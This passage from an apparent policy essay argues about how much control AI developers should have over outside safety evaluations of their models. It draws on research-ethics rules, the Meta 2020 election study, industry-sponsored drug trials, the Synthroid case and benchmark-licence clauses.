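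Under the article, researchers also have duties to the individuals involved. If evaluators interview a developer's engineers without the company's permission, they must tell the engineers so, explain what the company thinks of the research if they know, and warn them of the possible consequences. An engineer who describes a skipped safety check could lose their job, so the researchers must protect the engineer's identity and store the interview notes securely, even though the company has no right to a say in the questions.

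### Communities that approve research about themselves

Separate requirements for First Nations, Inuit and Métis organisations qualify Article 3.6 and give some groups the kind of power that a developer might want.

When research is likely to affect an Indigenous community's welfare, the Panel on Research Ethics requires researchers to seek engagement with the community. How much engagement depends on the study and what the community wants. If the community has a formal government, a designated body normally reviews and approves the proposal before the researchers recruit anyone. For a study of diabetes in Pond Inlet, Nunavut, researchers need permission from the Nunavut Research Institute, which will normally require the hamlet council's agreement. The local health committee may help run the project.

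Many First Nations communities have also adopted a code called OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession). It originated in a First Nations health survey and asserts communities' rights over research that affects them and over the resulting data. In the survey, communities appointed a regional organisation to hold the data, while local authorities decided who could use it and under what conditions.

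The argument for this power is that researchers abused Indigenous communities that lacked it. Outsiders defined and carried out most research on Indigenous peoples in Canada. The panel lists abuses that include taking sacred songs, stories and artefacts, violating community rules about human tissue and remains, failing to share data and benefits, and publishing information that misrepresented or stigmatised whole communities.

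Individual consent couldn't have prevented all of this. Suppose everyone in a study of alcohol use in a small town consents, and the published report makes the town notorious. Residents who never took part suffer too, and removing names doesn't help if readers can recognise the town. Collective approval lets the community prevent harm that its members couldn't prevent individually.

Little of this applies to a large AI developer. Outside researchers have no comparable history of exploiting such companies. The panel is concerned about a serious imbalance of power between researchers and participants, but in AI evaluation the developer usually has more power than the evaluators, who depend on it for access and often for money. A company's staff may suffer if a test damages its reputation, but without the test, an unsafe model may harm other people.

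The analogy between communities and developers is strongest for confidential knowledge. A community may restrict who can learn about a ceremony, and a company may restrict who can see its model's weights. In both cases, researchers can agree beforehand on what they won't disclose. This supports the limited power discussed earlier, which lets developers protect secrets but not choose the tasks.

A small developer could say that it's the weaker party when a national institute tests its only product. A wrong result could ruin a company of ten people. That is a good reason to let it see the method, point out errors and publish a reply. But the company doesn't need power over correct results to avoid the harm from a wrong one.

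Communities' power also has limits. Under Article 9.7 of TCPS 2, researchers may critically examine Indigenous governments and organisations without the usual engagement of community leaders. Under Article 9.6, they should also consider people who have no voice in the formal leadership. If researchers and a community can't agree on what the data mean, the researchers must either let the community state its view or report the disagreement accurately (Article 9.17), but the community can't block publication. A developer that can forbid an evaluator to publish therefore has a power that TCPS 2 doesn't give even to communities that researchers have abused in the past.

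The argument for community approval may apply better to communities whose data is used in AI evaluation than to developers, who would be a strange choice to represent those communities. If a hospital wants to test a diagnostic system on one community's health records, that community has a claim to be consulted. So do speakers of a language whose stories and conversations are used in a benchmark. The panel suggests that its guidance may be useful for other distinct communities.

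A community may also choose not to influence a study. The panel describes one that supports independent research so that it can use scientifically defensible results to back its position in a negotiation. A developer that wants a regulator to believe its safety claims has the same reason not to influence an evaluation's design.

### Partners who help design a study

In transdisciplinary research, academics work with people outside universities, such as farmers, patients or city officials, who help frame the question and choose the methods. The Panel on Research Ethics describes a closely related approach, participatory research, in which the people under study help define the project, collect and analyse the data, and act on the results. If such collaboration is good practice, a developer could present its review of a test as one more partner's contribution.

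Partners can improve a design because they know things that researchers don't. In one of the panel's examples, an Inuit community invites a researcher to help document its housing shortage. Residents know who has relatives sleeping on the sofa, and a survey that counted only registered tenants would miss those relatives. The residents also want the numbers to persuade government officials, who may check the figures.

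That last motive shows both the strength and the danger of shared design. The community will live with the results, so it wants a study that finds the real problem, but it might also want the problem to look as large as possible. One remedy is to include partners who want different things. The panel gives the example of a study of access to public housing in Prince Albert, Saskatchewan, where a First Nations tribal council, the local Métis association, and urban Indigenous and women's organisations may work with the city council. Some of the other partners would probably resist a question that suited the city but hid the waiting list. When a developer and an evaluator design a safety test alone, nobody represents the people a dangerous model might hurt unless the evaluator does.

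The panel also wants research agreements to set out, before recruitment begins, each side's responsibilities for design, data, analysis and publication, and a way to resolve disagreements between the partners. As with other community research, the partners may comment on the findings but can't suppress them.

Heiss and Freiling would limit collaborations with industry to topics without a conflict of interest. They accept that such partnerships can be fruitful in technological research that is less politically sensitive. For AI, this would allow a developer to help design a study of how to make a model run faster, but not one that assesses whether the model is safe to release. However, some questions can't be answered without the company's cooperation. In 2020, a group of academics facing this choice decided to work with the company and tried to build in enough protection.

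### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram election study

In spring 2020, Meta began a partnership with outside academics to study the effects of its platforms Facebook and Instagram during the US presidential election. Joshua Tucker and Talia Stroud led the academic side. The plan grew to 17 papers, and the first four appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023.

Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent rapporteur. He observed about 350 online meetings, held 41 interviews with Meta researchers and academic team members, and read drafts, emails and the project's governing documents. He published his verdict in *Science* and explained it to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

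Formally, the academics decided on the research design, the interpretation of the analyses and the framing of the papers, though Meta could refuse things on privacy or legal grounds. Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. The lead author of every paper was an outside academic, but Meta employees were co-authors, for instance on *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023). A separate paper on the feed algorithm, which had 12 Meta co-authors, states that Meta had no right to approve it before publication, as University College Dublin notes.

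When Wagner joined in June 2020, the teams were also rushing to design the studies, preregister them, and get approval from the universities' ethics boards and a private one. Those boards could protect the Facebook users who took part, but it wasn't their job to protect the academics from Meta.

In practice, Meta could refuse proposals for reasons other than privacy or legal problems. Some academics wanted to invent new features for Facebook and test whether those features reduced polarisation. Meta let them study changes such as deactivating an account or showing posts in reverse chronological order, but wouldn't let them try new designs. Meta also kept the raw data on individual users to itself. The academics could check code and watch on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran an analysis, but they couldn't load the data onto their own computers and explore it.

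One team asked Meta for data on who follows whom, which is important for understanding how information spreads, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, an academic mentioned the missing data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have done it. When reminded of the refusal, the researcher said that another team in the project had a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding or Meta had held something back. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything.

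On methods, however, Wagner saw Meta's researchers readily offer suggestions. The two sides often disagreed, and the academics made the final choice, sometimes taking Meta's advice. By Wagner's account, this right to comment worked well, and the problems he noticed were over access.

Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments on the platforms, which they told Wagner were the least likely to show large effects. The academics agreed, and there were innocent reasons for this order, since the experiments were quicker to analyse and more likely to get into a leading journal. But as a result, the first headlines were mostly about how little Facebook seemed to matter, and a broad account of what people saw on the platform came later.

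Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous, ethical and trustworthy, but that the project shouldn't be a model for others because it was "independence by permission from Meta". He argued that truly independent research on social media can't rely wholly on the company for funding, and that researchers must have the raw data, be able to learn how the platform works from people inside it, and guide the order of the work.

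Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, presented the results as further evidence that key features of its platforms don't by themselves cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers, but held it back when two of the academics, Tucker and Stroud, objected.

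### The algorithm that changed during the experiment

The most damaging criticism came a year later and concerned something no agreement on study design had covered. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the researchers had compared Facebook's normal feed, which an algorithm ranks, with a feed in reverse chronological order. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed.

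In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The original paper hadn't reported these changes. Because of them, the feed used for comparison wasn't the normal one for much of the experiment. Using another Facebook dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after election day.

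If the share of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the algorithmic feed was 59.1. As a rough estimate, if the emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment and didn't affect the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed's share without them would have been 59.1 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, which is only 22% lower than the chronological feed's. If the changes took effect on election day, 3 November, they covered 51 of the 91 days, and the share without them would have been about 32% lower. On either assumption, the algorithm still reduces untrustworthy content, but by much less than the paper reported.

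These figures could be wrong in either direction. The original study counted posts as untrustworthy if they came from users with two or more reports against them, whereas Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets. They also note that a surge of election misinformation might have hidden part of the changes' effect, in which case the ordinary algorithm did even worse.

The original authors replied that their conclusions stood. They had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and their paper warned that a different ranking system might give different results. They agreed that readers shouldn't apply the findings to other periods. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but a weaker defence of the impression it left, since few readers of the paper would have known that Facebook made dozens of emergency changes during the period studied.

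The two sides also differed on what Meta had told the researchers. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced changes publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them widely. Meta told the editor it had been forthcoming.

Nobody has shown that Meta changed the algorithm to influence the study, and the disputed election gave it an obvious other reason to act. But the change could affect the result whatever Meta's motive. The academics had committed to their plans by preregistering the experiment, while Meta remained free to change the algorithm they were studying. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knew it was being studied could deliberately make such a change to improve its image. An AI developer creates the same problem if it updates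 a model's safeguards halfway through a test, even unintentionally.

Heiss and Freiling conclude that preregistration protects some parts of a study but not the choice of questions or access to data. They don't blame the academics, and the project was more open than most company research. A Dartmouth page links the project's papers to preregistrations, survey questions, data and code, so outsiders can check the published analyses, but they can't repeat the experiment without Meta.

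Even critics such as Bagchi and colleagues depended on Meta for data. They worked without the company's involvement, but Meta had supplied their data under an agreement and, by their account, hadn't updated it since 2022. Laws that require companies to share data could reduce this dependence. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from very large platforms, although Heiss and Freiling cite early findings that many platforms reject or delay applications without clear reasons.

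Another answer is to run experiments that don't need the company's cooperation. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from the New York University research centre CSMaP, describes a commentary by Tucker, one of the leaders of the Meta project, and his colleague Jenny Allen. The commentary responds to a new experiment that reordered people's social media feeds and changed how they felt about political opponents. Tucker and Allen note that experiments on a platform's features generally require the platform's collaboration, which is rarely given. The same approach can work for AI systems already on sale, but outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access.

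### When agreeing on the design strengthens the evidence

A developer could still point out that in some respected scientific procedures, interested parties or people with power over publication approve a design beforehand. The two closest to developer review and veto are adversarial collaboration and Registered Reports.

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree about a claim design a test of it together. Each side records what it expects and what result would count against its view, and a neutral person often settles disputes. In the intrusion example, the developer might predict that the model will solve at most four of the forty items, and the evaluator might predict at least twelve. If both have accepted the items and scoring as fair and the model solves fifteen, the developer can't easily complain that the items were unrealistic.

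This works partly because the two sides want opposite results, so each checks the test for flaws that favour the other. A developer and an evaluator don't always have opposed interests, though. An evaluator that wants access to the next model may give way on the ten difficult items, and the result will then look like an agreement between rivals when it was closer to a trade for access.

If the developer and the evaluator can't agree, the developer can withdraw access to the model, whereas a psychologist who leaves an adversarial collaboration usually can't stop the other side from running the experiment, because neither side controls access to human memory or reasoning. The developer can use the threat of withdrawal to get its way on every disputed item, and a neutral arbiter won't help unless the developer has irrevocably promised access beforehand.

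With a Registered Report, a journal sends the research question and methods to reviewers before the researchers collect their data. If the reviewers approve the plan, the journal commits in principle to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The reviewers have a real right of approval, since the paper can't go ahead as a Registered Report until they agree. This strengthens the evidence because the reviewers judge the method without knowing the results, and because the journal gives up its power to reject the paper if the results are disappointing.

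A developer with a veto over a test usually doesn't judge the method blind, since it may already have tried the items on its model. It may also keep its power over the report after approving the test.

The developer could give up that second power by promising, before the test, to let the evaluator publish any result. That would be an improvement, but not enough. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example reports every result honestly and still doubles the number of convictions, because he chooses the investigation. Someone other than the developer would have to approve the method, as a journal's reviewers do, and decide which of the developer's objections were sound.

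A journal's review can take months, while an evaluator may have only a few weeks before a launch, so a faster panel of independent specialists would probably suit AI tests better. But that panel could have approved every detail of the Facebook experiment and still missed the problem with the algorithm, unless it had also made Meta agree to report any changes during the experiment.

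## What happened where makers controlled tests of their own products

The Facebook study was one project, and an observer watched most of it. Medicine offers evidence on a far larger scale, because drug companies have for decades paid outside doctors to test their products, and ethics committees keep the written plans for those trials, called protocols, on file. The sponsor, often the drug's manufacturer, starts and manages the trial, and the investigators are the doctors who carry it out. The sponsor is in much the same position as an AI developer, and the investigators as an evaluator.

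Researchers know most about power over publication, because protocols often state it outright. Power over design is harder to count.

### What the trial agreements allowed

Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006), in *Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials*, read the protocols of 44 trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 had other constraints on publication, for a total of 40. A sponsor could hold up publication without refusing outright, by demanding new analyses when its own disagreed with the investigators', or by saying that it couldn't afford the analyses or was waiting for a patent. In 16 trials, the sponsor could see the results as they came in, and in another 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any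 reason. The published reports mentioned none of this. The team then read 44 protocols from 2004 and found constraints on publication in 41.

*Ghost authorship in industry-initiated randomised trials* examined the same 44 trials from the 1990s and found no protocol or paper stating that the investigators would write up the results.

*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined a larger sample of 647 protocols with some industry involvement, which six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication, and in 393 of those (86%) the company could reject manuscripts or at least review them. The researchers recorded these two powers separately but then merged them, partly because the protocols were so ambiguous, so the 86% includes both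 vetoes and rights to comment.

Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, used freedom of information requests to get the protocols and patient consent forms of 42 Danish trials with industry involvement, approved in late 2012 and early 2013. The investigators' right to publish was explicitly limited in 30 trials, including 29 of the 32 that companies fully sponsored. Investigators could ignore the sponsor's comments on a manuscript in 14 trials but had to comply with them in 13. The sponsor could delay publication in 21 trials and could stop the trial without a specific reason in 23.

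None of the 30 consent forms told patients about the limits on publication. Many people join trials partly to help future patients, but unpublished results don't help those patients. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to read the documents, so they couldn't publish detailed examples.

These studies count the powers sponsors had on paper but don't show how often sponsors used them. A company might put the same clause in every contract and rarely invoke it. Even then, an investigator who knows about the clause may write more cautiously, much as an evaluator may avoid proposing a test it expects the developer to refuse.

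### Who had the final say on the design

*Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) examined the 200 most recent fully industry-funded trials of drugs, vaccines and devices in leading medical journals, published between 2014 and 2017. Academics and funders designed most of the trials together, but funders took part in the analysis of 73% of them and academics in only 40%. In only 8 of the 200 trials, academics did everything without the funder or a company it had hired.

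The researchers also surveyed the lead academic on each trial, and 80 of the 200 responded. Of these, 29 said academics had the final say on the design, while 43 said the funder took part in the final decision. One wrote that the company obviously has to agree to the design because it pays for the trial. Another had advised the sponsor extensively and felt that it listened, but the sponsor didn't need the academics' signature before finalising the protocol.

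Academics sometimes won disputes with sponsors. One respondent described a sponsor that didn't want a placebo group in its trial. The academics insisted on one so that they could judge the drug's safety, and the sponsor eventually agreed, provided the placebo patients got the drug later. If the sponsor had refused, the trial could still have produced a respectable paper, and readers wouldn't have known that anyone had asked for a placebo group.

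Most respondents liked working with industry. Only 9 reported disagreements with the funder, mostly minor, and only 3 reported a delay in publication. But the survey covered academics whose trials had reached a leading journal, so it would not have reached the lead academic of a trial that a sponsor had blocked from publication. The 120 who didn't answer may also have had different experiences, although their trials appeared similar.

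Eight respondents said that their contract let the funder review the manuscript but not approve it. In six of those trials, however, the funder's employees were co-authors. Authors normally have to agree before a paper is published, so the company had an approval right that the contract didn't mention. An AI evaluator that invites the developer's staff to co-write its report could give the developer the same right without realizing it.

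Rasmussen and Lundh (2018), in *Shining a light on industry collaboration*, describe academics who said the funder ran every research meeting and effectively made the decisions.

### How a design can decide the result

A company can get a favourable result without inventing or hiding any data. Suppose two rival firms sell identical schizophrenia drugs. At the standard dose, each drug relieves symptoms in 60% of patients and causes tremors in 10%. Half the dose relieves symptoms in 45%, and double the dose causes tremors in 30%. Either firm can compare the standard dose of its own drug with half a dose of its rival's and truthfully report that its drug relieves symptoms in more patients. It can also compare the standard dose of its own drug with a double dose of its rival's and truthfully report that its drug causes tremors in fewer patients.

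Dose is one of several choices that work like this, and each has a counterpart in an AI test.

| Choice | In a drug trial | In the intrusion test |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator | Test the drug against a placebo when a good treatment already exists | Compare people using the new model with people using last year's, so that the new one seems to add little |
| Dose | Give patients too little or too much of the rival drug | Give the model too few attempts or a poor harness |
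| Outcome | Count the symptom that the drug improves most | Report average success when an attacker needs to succeed only once |
| Population | Leave out older or sicker patients | Leave out the items on moving between machines |

The decision about when to stop a trial can also distort its results. Suppose a sponsor tests a drug that does nothing, checks the results five times at equal intervals, and stops as soon as the difference reaches the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The sponsor has about a 14% chance of finding a "significant" difference, because each check is another opportunity for a false positive. Paludan-Müller and colleagues cite a 2010 review in which trials that stopped early for benefit exaggerated the effect by 29%, compared with trials of the same treatments that didn't stop early. They also mention drotrecogin alfa, a drug for severe infection. Regulators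 approved it after a trial that had stopped early because the drug seemed to work. A later trial found no significant benefit, and Eli Lilly withdrew the drug in 2011. The case shows why stopping early is risky, but it isn't evidence that the company timed the stop to get a favorable result.

The best-known example of trial design favouring the sponsor comes from a 2006 paper by Heres and colleagues in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, whose title begins *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. All three drugs are antipsychotics, made by different companies. Heres and colleagues collected 42 reports of head-to-head antipsychotic trials, 33 of them sponsored by drug companies, and found that the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug in 90% of the sponsored studies. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions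 when different companies sponsored them. The researchers pointed to the doses, how fast doctors raised them, the choice of patients, the statistical methods, and the way the papers described their findings as possible reasons.

Trials of cholesterol drugs show a similar pattern. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined trials that compared one statin with another. It found that the odds of a significant result in favour of the drug being tested were about 20 times higher when its maker had funded the trial. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 93, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but even the low end would be a large effect.

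Companies can also avoid testing their drugs against competitors' drugs. *Academic vs. industry-sponsored trials* cites a study of 577 randomised trials involving the 15 companies that sponsored the most. Only 18 compared active drugs from different companies. A doctor choosing between rival drugs would usually have found no direct comparison, even if no company had refused one.

### Do companies simply back winners?

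*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combines studies that compare industry-sponsored medical research with other research. It is published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, and the latest edition is from 2017. In that edition, industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on whether the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the first figure as moderate-quality evidence and the second as low-quality. Industry-sponsored studies were also less likely to draw conclusions that matched their own results.

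Sloppy work doesn't explain the gap, since Cochrane found that industry studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias and did better on blinding. *Methodological Quality and Risk of Bias Assessment of Cardiovascular Disease Research* reports that 85% of industry-funded heart disease trials from 2017 properly concealed which treatment the next patient would get, compared with 64% of the others. The standard checks cover how well researchers carried out a trial, so a trial can pass them and still compare a drug with half a dose of its rival.

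Company-funded trials could also produce more favourable results without being biased, because trials are expensive and a sensible company funds those it expects to succeed. Suppose half of 100 candidate drugs work, and every trial is run honestly and gives the right answer. A public funder that tests all 100 will get favourable results in 50% of its trials. A company whose early experiments let it drop 21 of the 50 useless drugs will test 79, and 50 of those, or 63%, will succeed. That is 1.27 times the public funder's rate, the same as Cochrane's figure.

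So neither the Cochrane ratio nor a raw success rate shows whether sponsors bias their trials or choose their drugs well. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding, but the companies may have kept the most promising drugs for their own trials.

The head-to-head trials are harder to explain this way. If olanzapine were really better than risperidone, both makers would have some idea of this, and only olanzapine's would want to pay for a trial comparing them. The resulting trials would then agree with each other, rather than each drug beating the other in some of them. But if the two drugs are about equal, chance will favour each about half the time, and companies that publish only their wins will produce the same contradiction. Heres and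 colleagues' evidence therefore counts against the idea that sponsors just have better drugs, but it can't show how much of the pattern comes from trial design and how much from selective reporting.

Another approach is to compare commercially funded trials with other trials on the same question. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight such studies, covering 2,725 trials in 264 meta-analyses (pooled analyses of similar trials). It used a ratio of odds ratios, where a figure below 1 means commercially funded trials made treatments look better than comparable trials did.

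| Comparison | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All eight studies together | 0.95 | 0.85 to 1.06 |
| Commercial funding alone | 1.06 | 0.95 to 1.17 |
| High risk that the funder influenced the trial | 0.88 | 0.79 to 0.97 |

A ratio of 0.88 means that if independent trials found that a drug cut the odds of a heart attack by 20% (an odds ratio of 0.80), trials with a high risk of funder influence would on average find a cut of 30% (0.80 × 0.88 = 0.70). Funded trials without that risk showed no such exaggeration, which suggests that funders' control over trials matters more than their money.

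That would be an important finding for AI evaluation, where developers often pay, but it isn't secure. The researchers planned the comparison in advance, which strengthens it, but they say it needs confirmation. Companies may also control some kinds of trial more tightly than others, and those trials might differ in other ways. A newer project called COMFIT has pooled data from 4,936 trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, reports the project's preliminary ratio for commercial funding itself as 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). If the main analysis confirms this, the earlier, reassuring figure for funding alone will look doubtful.

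Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, rejects the idea of a distinct funding bias. He argues that nobody has identified a clear mechanism or produced compelling evidence of systematic error, and that critics stigmatise private research because of its source. He's right that company funding doesn't prove a trial's result wrong. But a sponsor's choice of dose or comparator is a clear mechanism, even if its average effect is hard to measure.

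Sponsors don't always want the largest effect. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports larger effects in animal experiments done without industry money. One plausible reason is that a company needs accurate results to decide whether to fund expensive human trials, while an academic may gain from exciting results.

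Much of this research comes from overlapping teams, many of them Danish, and several people worked on the protocol studies, the survey and the pooled analyses. Kasenda and colleagues' study was led from Switzerland, so it provides some independent check on the findings about publication rights.

### Synthroid

One well-documented case shows how a sponsor behaved when a design it had agreed to produced an unwelcome result, which the averages can't show. Synthroid was the leading brand of levothyroxine, a synthetic thyroid hormone that patients often take for life. In 1987, its maker, Flint Laboratories, arranged for Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with competing products. If the trial showed that they weren't equivalent, doctors would have a reason to keep prescribing Synthroid, which was more expensive.

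The company and Dong agreed on a detailed protocol, and company staff visited during the trial to check the work. Under the contract, she couldn't publish the data without the company's written consent. The final analysis covered 22 women, who took four products in turn for six weeks each. By the end of 1990, Dong had found that all four were equivalent.

Boots, which had taken over Flint, then complained to university officials about the study's selection of patients, its statistics and much else. The university investigated and found only minor problems. Dong submitted the paper to the medical journal *JAMA*, which accepted it after peer review and planned to publish it in January 1995. Boots invoked the consent clause. The university's lawyers told Dong that they would not help defend her if the company sued, and she withdrew the paper shortly before it was due to appear. Meanwhile, company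 scientists published their own critical analysis of her data in another journal.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1996. After pressure from the US Food and Drug Administration, Synthroid's new owner, Knoll, agreed to the paper's publication. *JAMA* published it in April 1997, more than six years after the trial ended. Dong and her co-authors estimated that switching to the cheaper products could save Americans $356 million a year. *Thyroid Storm*, an editorial in the same issue by Drummond Rennie, an editor at *JAMA*, recounts the history.

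The company maintained that the study was flawed, and its scientific objections weren't absurd. Thyroid specialists kept arguing for years about how to test whether two versions of the hormone are equivalent. But the company had helped write the method, and if it thought 22 patients were too few or the measurements too crude, it could have said so in 1987. It raised its main objections after it knew the result.

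When the company approved Dong's protocol, it didn't promise to accept the outcome, give up later objections, or let her publish. The Synthroid case suggests that giving an AI developer the right to approve an evaluation's method won't settle arguments about that method in advance unless the contract says so. The company's veto over publication caused most of the harm in this case. A developer without that veto could still attack a method it had approved, but it couldn't keep readers from judging the dispute for themselves.

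One case can't show how often this happens, and this one became famous because it was extreme. But it does show that the clauses in the Danish protocols sometimes had practical effect.

### Seeds and databases

Dong needed the company's consent to publish. Scientists who study crops or software have sometimes needed the maker's permission even when anyone could buy the product.

Farmers who bought genetically modified seed in the United States had to sign an agreement with the company that commonly barred research on the crop, so scientists couldn't simply buy insect-resistant maize seed and test how well it worked. In February 2009, 26 university specialists in maize pests complained to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which relied on such research to regulate the crops. They wrote that "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions". They withheld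 their names because their work depended on the companies' cooperation.

The companies argued that they held patents, that regulators made them responsible for how people grew the crops, and that some of them already had broad research agreements with universities. Those agreements allowed a good deal of work, but the companies decided which universities got one and on what terms.

Later in 2009, after talks between scientists and companies, the American Seed Trade Association published principles that let public researchers study seed already on the market and publish their findings without asking permission for each experiment. The principles were voluntary and did not cover seed not yet on sale. AI evaluators face the same division between released and unreleased models.

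In 1983, David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published a comparison of database systems in which Oracle's did badly. Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, reportedly tried to get DeWitt fired. Oracle then added a term to its software licence forbidding customers to disclose benchmark results without its consent. Other vendors copied the term, which people in the industry call the DeWitt clause.

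Vendors have no say over how researchers under such a clause design and run their tests, but academic papers often hide the product's name. A well-known 2009 comparison of large-scale data systems by Pavlo and colleagues, for example, identifies one commercial database only as "DBMS-X". Readers learn how fast it was but can't use that to choose a product.

Vendors defend the bans by saying that a badly configured database will look slow, and that a rival may configure it badly on purpose. AI developers make the same complaint about weak elicitation, and it is often fair. But a vendor could respond to a bad test by publishing better settings and its own results. In 2021, the database company Databricks dropped its ban, on the condition that competitors who tested its product let it test theirs.

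### What AI evaluation shares with these fields

Before a model is released, an AI evaluator depends on the developer much as a drug investigator depends on the sponsor. Outsiders also can't read the contracts that set the terms, as was the case in many of the Danish trials.

Drug regulators can demand trials and examine the data, and they sometimes influence the design. In Rasmussen and colleagues' survey, 10 respondents said that a regulator had the main say over the comparator, the outcomes or the final design. When an AI developer deals with a private evaluator, there is often nobody in that role. A drug also stays the same during a trial, whereas a developer can update its model partway through testing, as Facebook did with its algorithm.

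Many AI tests take days rather than years, and once a model is on sale, other people can repeat a suspicious test for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. A misleading AI result may therefore not last as long as a misleading drug trial, so the medical figures are a poor guide to the size of the problem in AI. But a maker who chooses the comparator, dose or stopping point can affect a result in the same way whatever the product is.

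### The rules that followed, and whether they worked

In September 2001, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which represents leading journals, published a joint statement, *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*. The editors said they would not publish a study if its conditions gave the sponsor sole control of the data or let it withhold publication. They also wanted authors to disclose the sponsor's role. Under the committee's softer standing recommendations, which Kasenda and colleagues quote, editors "may choose not to consider" such an article.

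The protocols show little sign of improvement after the editors' statement. Constraints on publication appeared in 40 of 44 Danish trials before the statement and 41 of 44 after it, and in 29 of the 32 fully industry-sponsored trials from 2012 and 2013. The samples differ somewhat, and sponsors may have become less willing to use their powers, so this doesn't prove that the statement failed, but the clauses were still common a decade later.

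Authors did begin to make statements about access to data, but readers can learn little from many of them. Of the 144 papers in Rasmussen and colleagues' sample that reported access, only 9 specified what kind of data the authors could see. In 52 other papers, the authors merely vouched for the data. The researchers could compare 73 papers with the lead academic's own answer, and in 5 cases the academic denied having the access the paper described.

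More than 150 medical journals have endorsed SPIRIT, a checklist of what a trial protocol should contain. Item 3c of the 2025 version covers the role of the sponsor and funders in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting, "including any authority over these activities". Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues (2025) write in *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* that a protocol should state who makes the final decision on each of these, whether the sponsor may review or comment on the manuscript, and what the researchers have done to limit the sponsor's influence. Another item covers who can see interim results and who decides whether to stop the trial. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* has a matching rule for the published report.

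Item 3c doesn't limit what a sponsor can control. A company could keep a veto over the whole design and comply fully by disclosing it. Readers would still benefit, because a disclosed veto is much less misleading than a hidden one.

It's too early to know how well the 2025 wording works, but the 2013 version already asked about the sponsor's role and authority. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite reviews of two samples of protocols from 2016. Only 61% of protocols in one sample and 39% in the other reported the role of the sponsor and funder. Even a complete protocol may be redacted before readers see it. MDedge reported that researchers, including Gøtzsche, had obtained protocols that sponsors had redacted. The redactions were most widespread in sections such as those on the analysis, outcomes, early stopping and the right to publish.

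Rasmussen and Lundh want academics to go further and refuse to work under such terms. Santhanam Sundar, a cancer doctor who discloses extensive work with industry, replied in The Scientist's *Industry partners extensively involved in trials they fund* that trials of new drugs are so costly and financially risky that independence is hard to guarantee. An investigator who refuses may also lose the trial to a more compliant colleague, so a rule that binds every journal, or every evaluator, has a better chance of working than individual refusals.

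Any disclosure rule also needs someone to check the disclosures. Kasenda and colleagues compared 268 protocols with the resulting papers and found that 197 of the papers (74%) didn't mention the publication agreement. In 25 papers, the authors suggested that they had been free to publish as they liked, but the protocols for 18 of those papers gave the company a right to restrict or review publication. The researchers found this out only because ethics committees had kept the protocols.

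## What AI developers and evaluators have agreed so far

AI evaluation has no equivalent of the ethics committees that kept drug trial protocols on file. Outsiders know about the contracts between developers and evaluators only from the parties' announcements, a few excerpts that OpenAI has published, and people who have talked to reporters.

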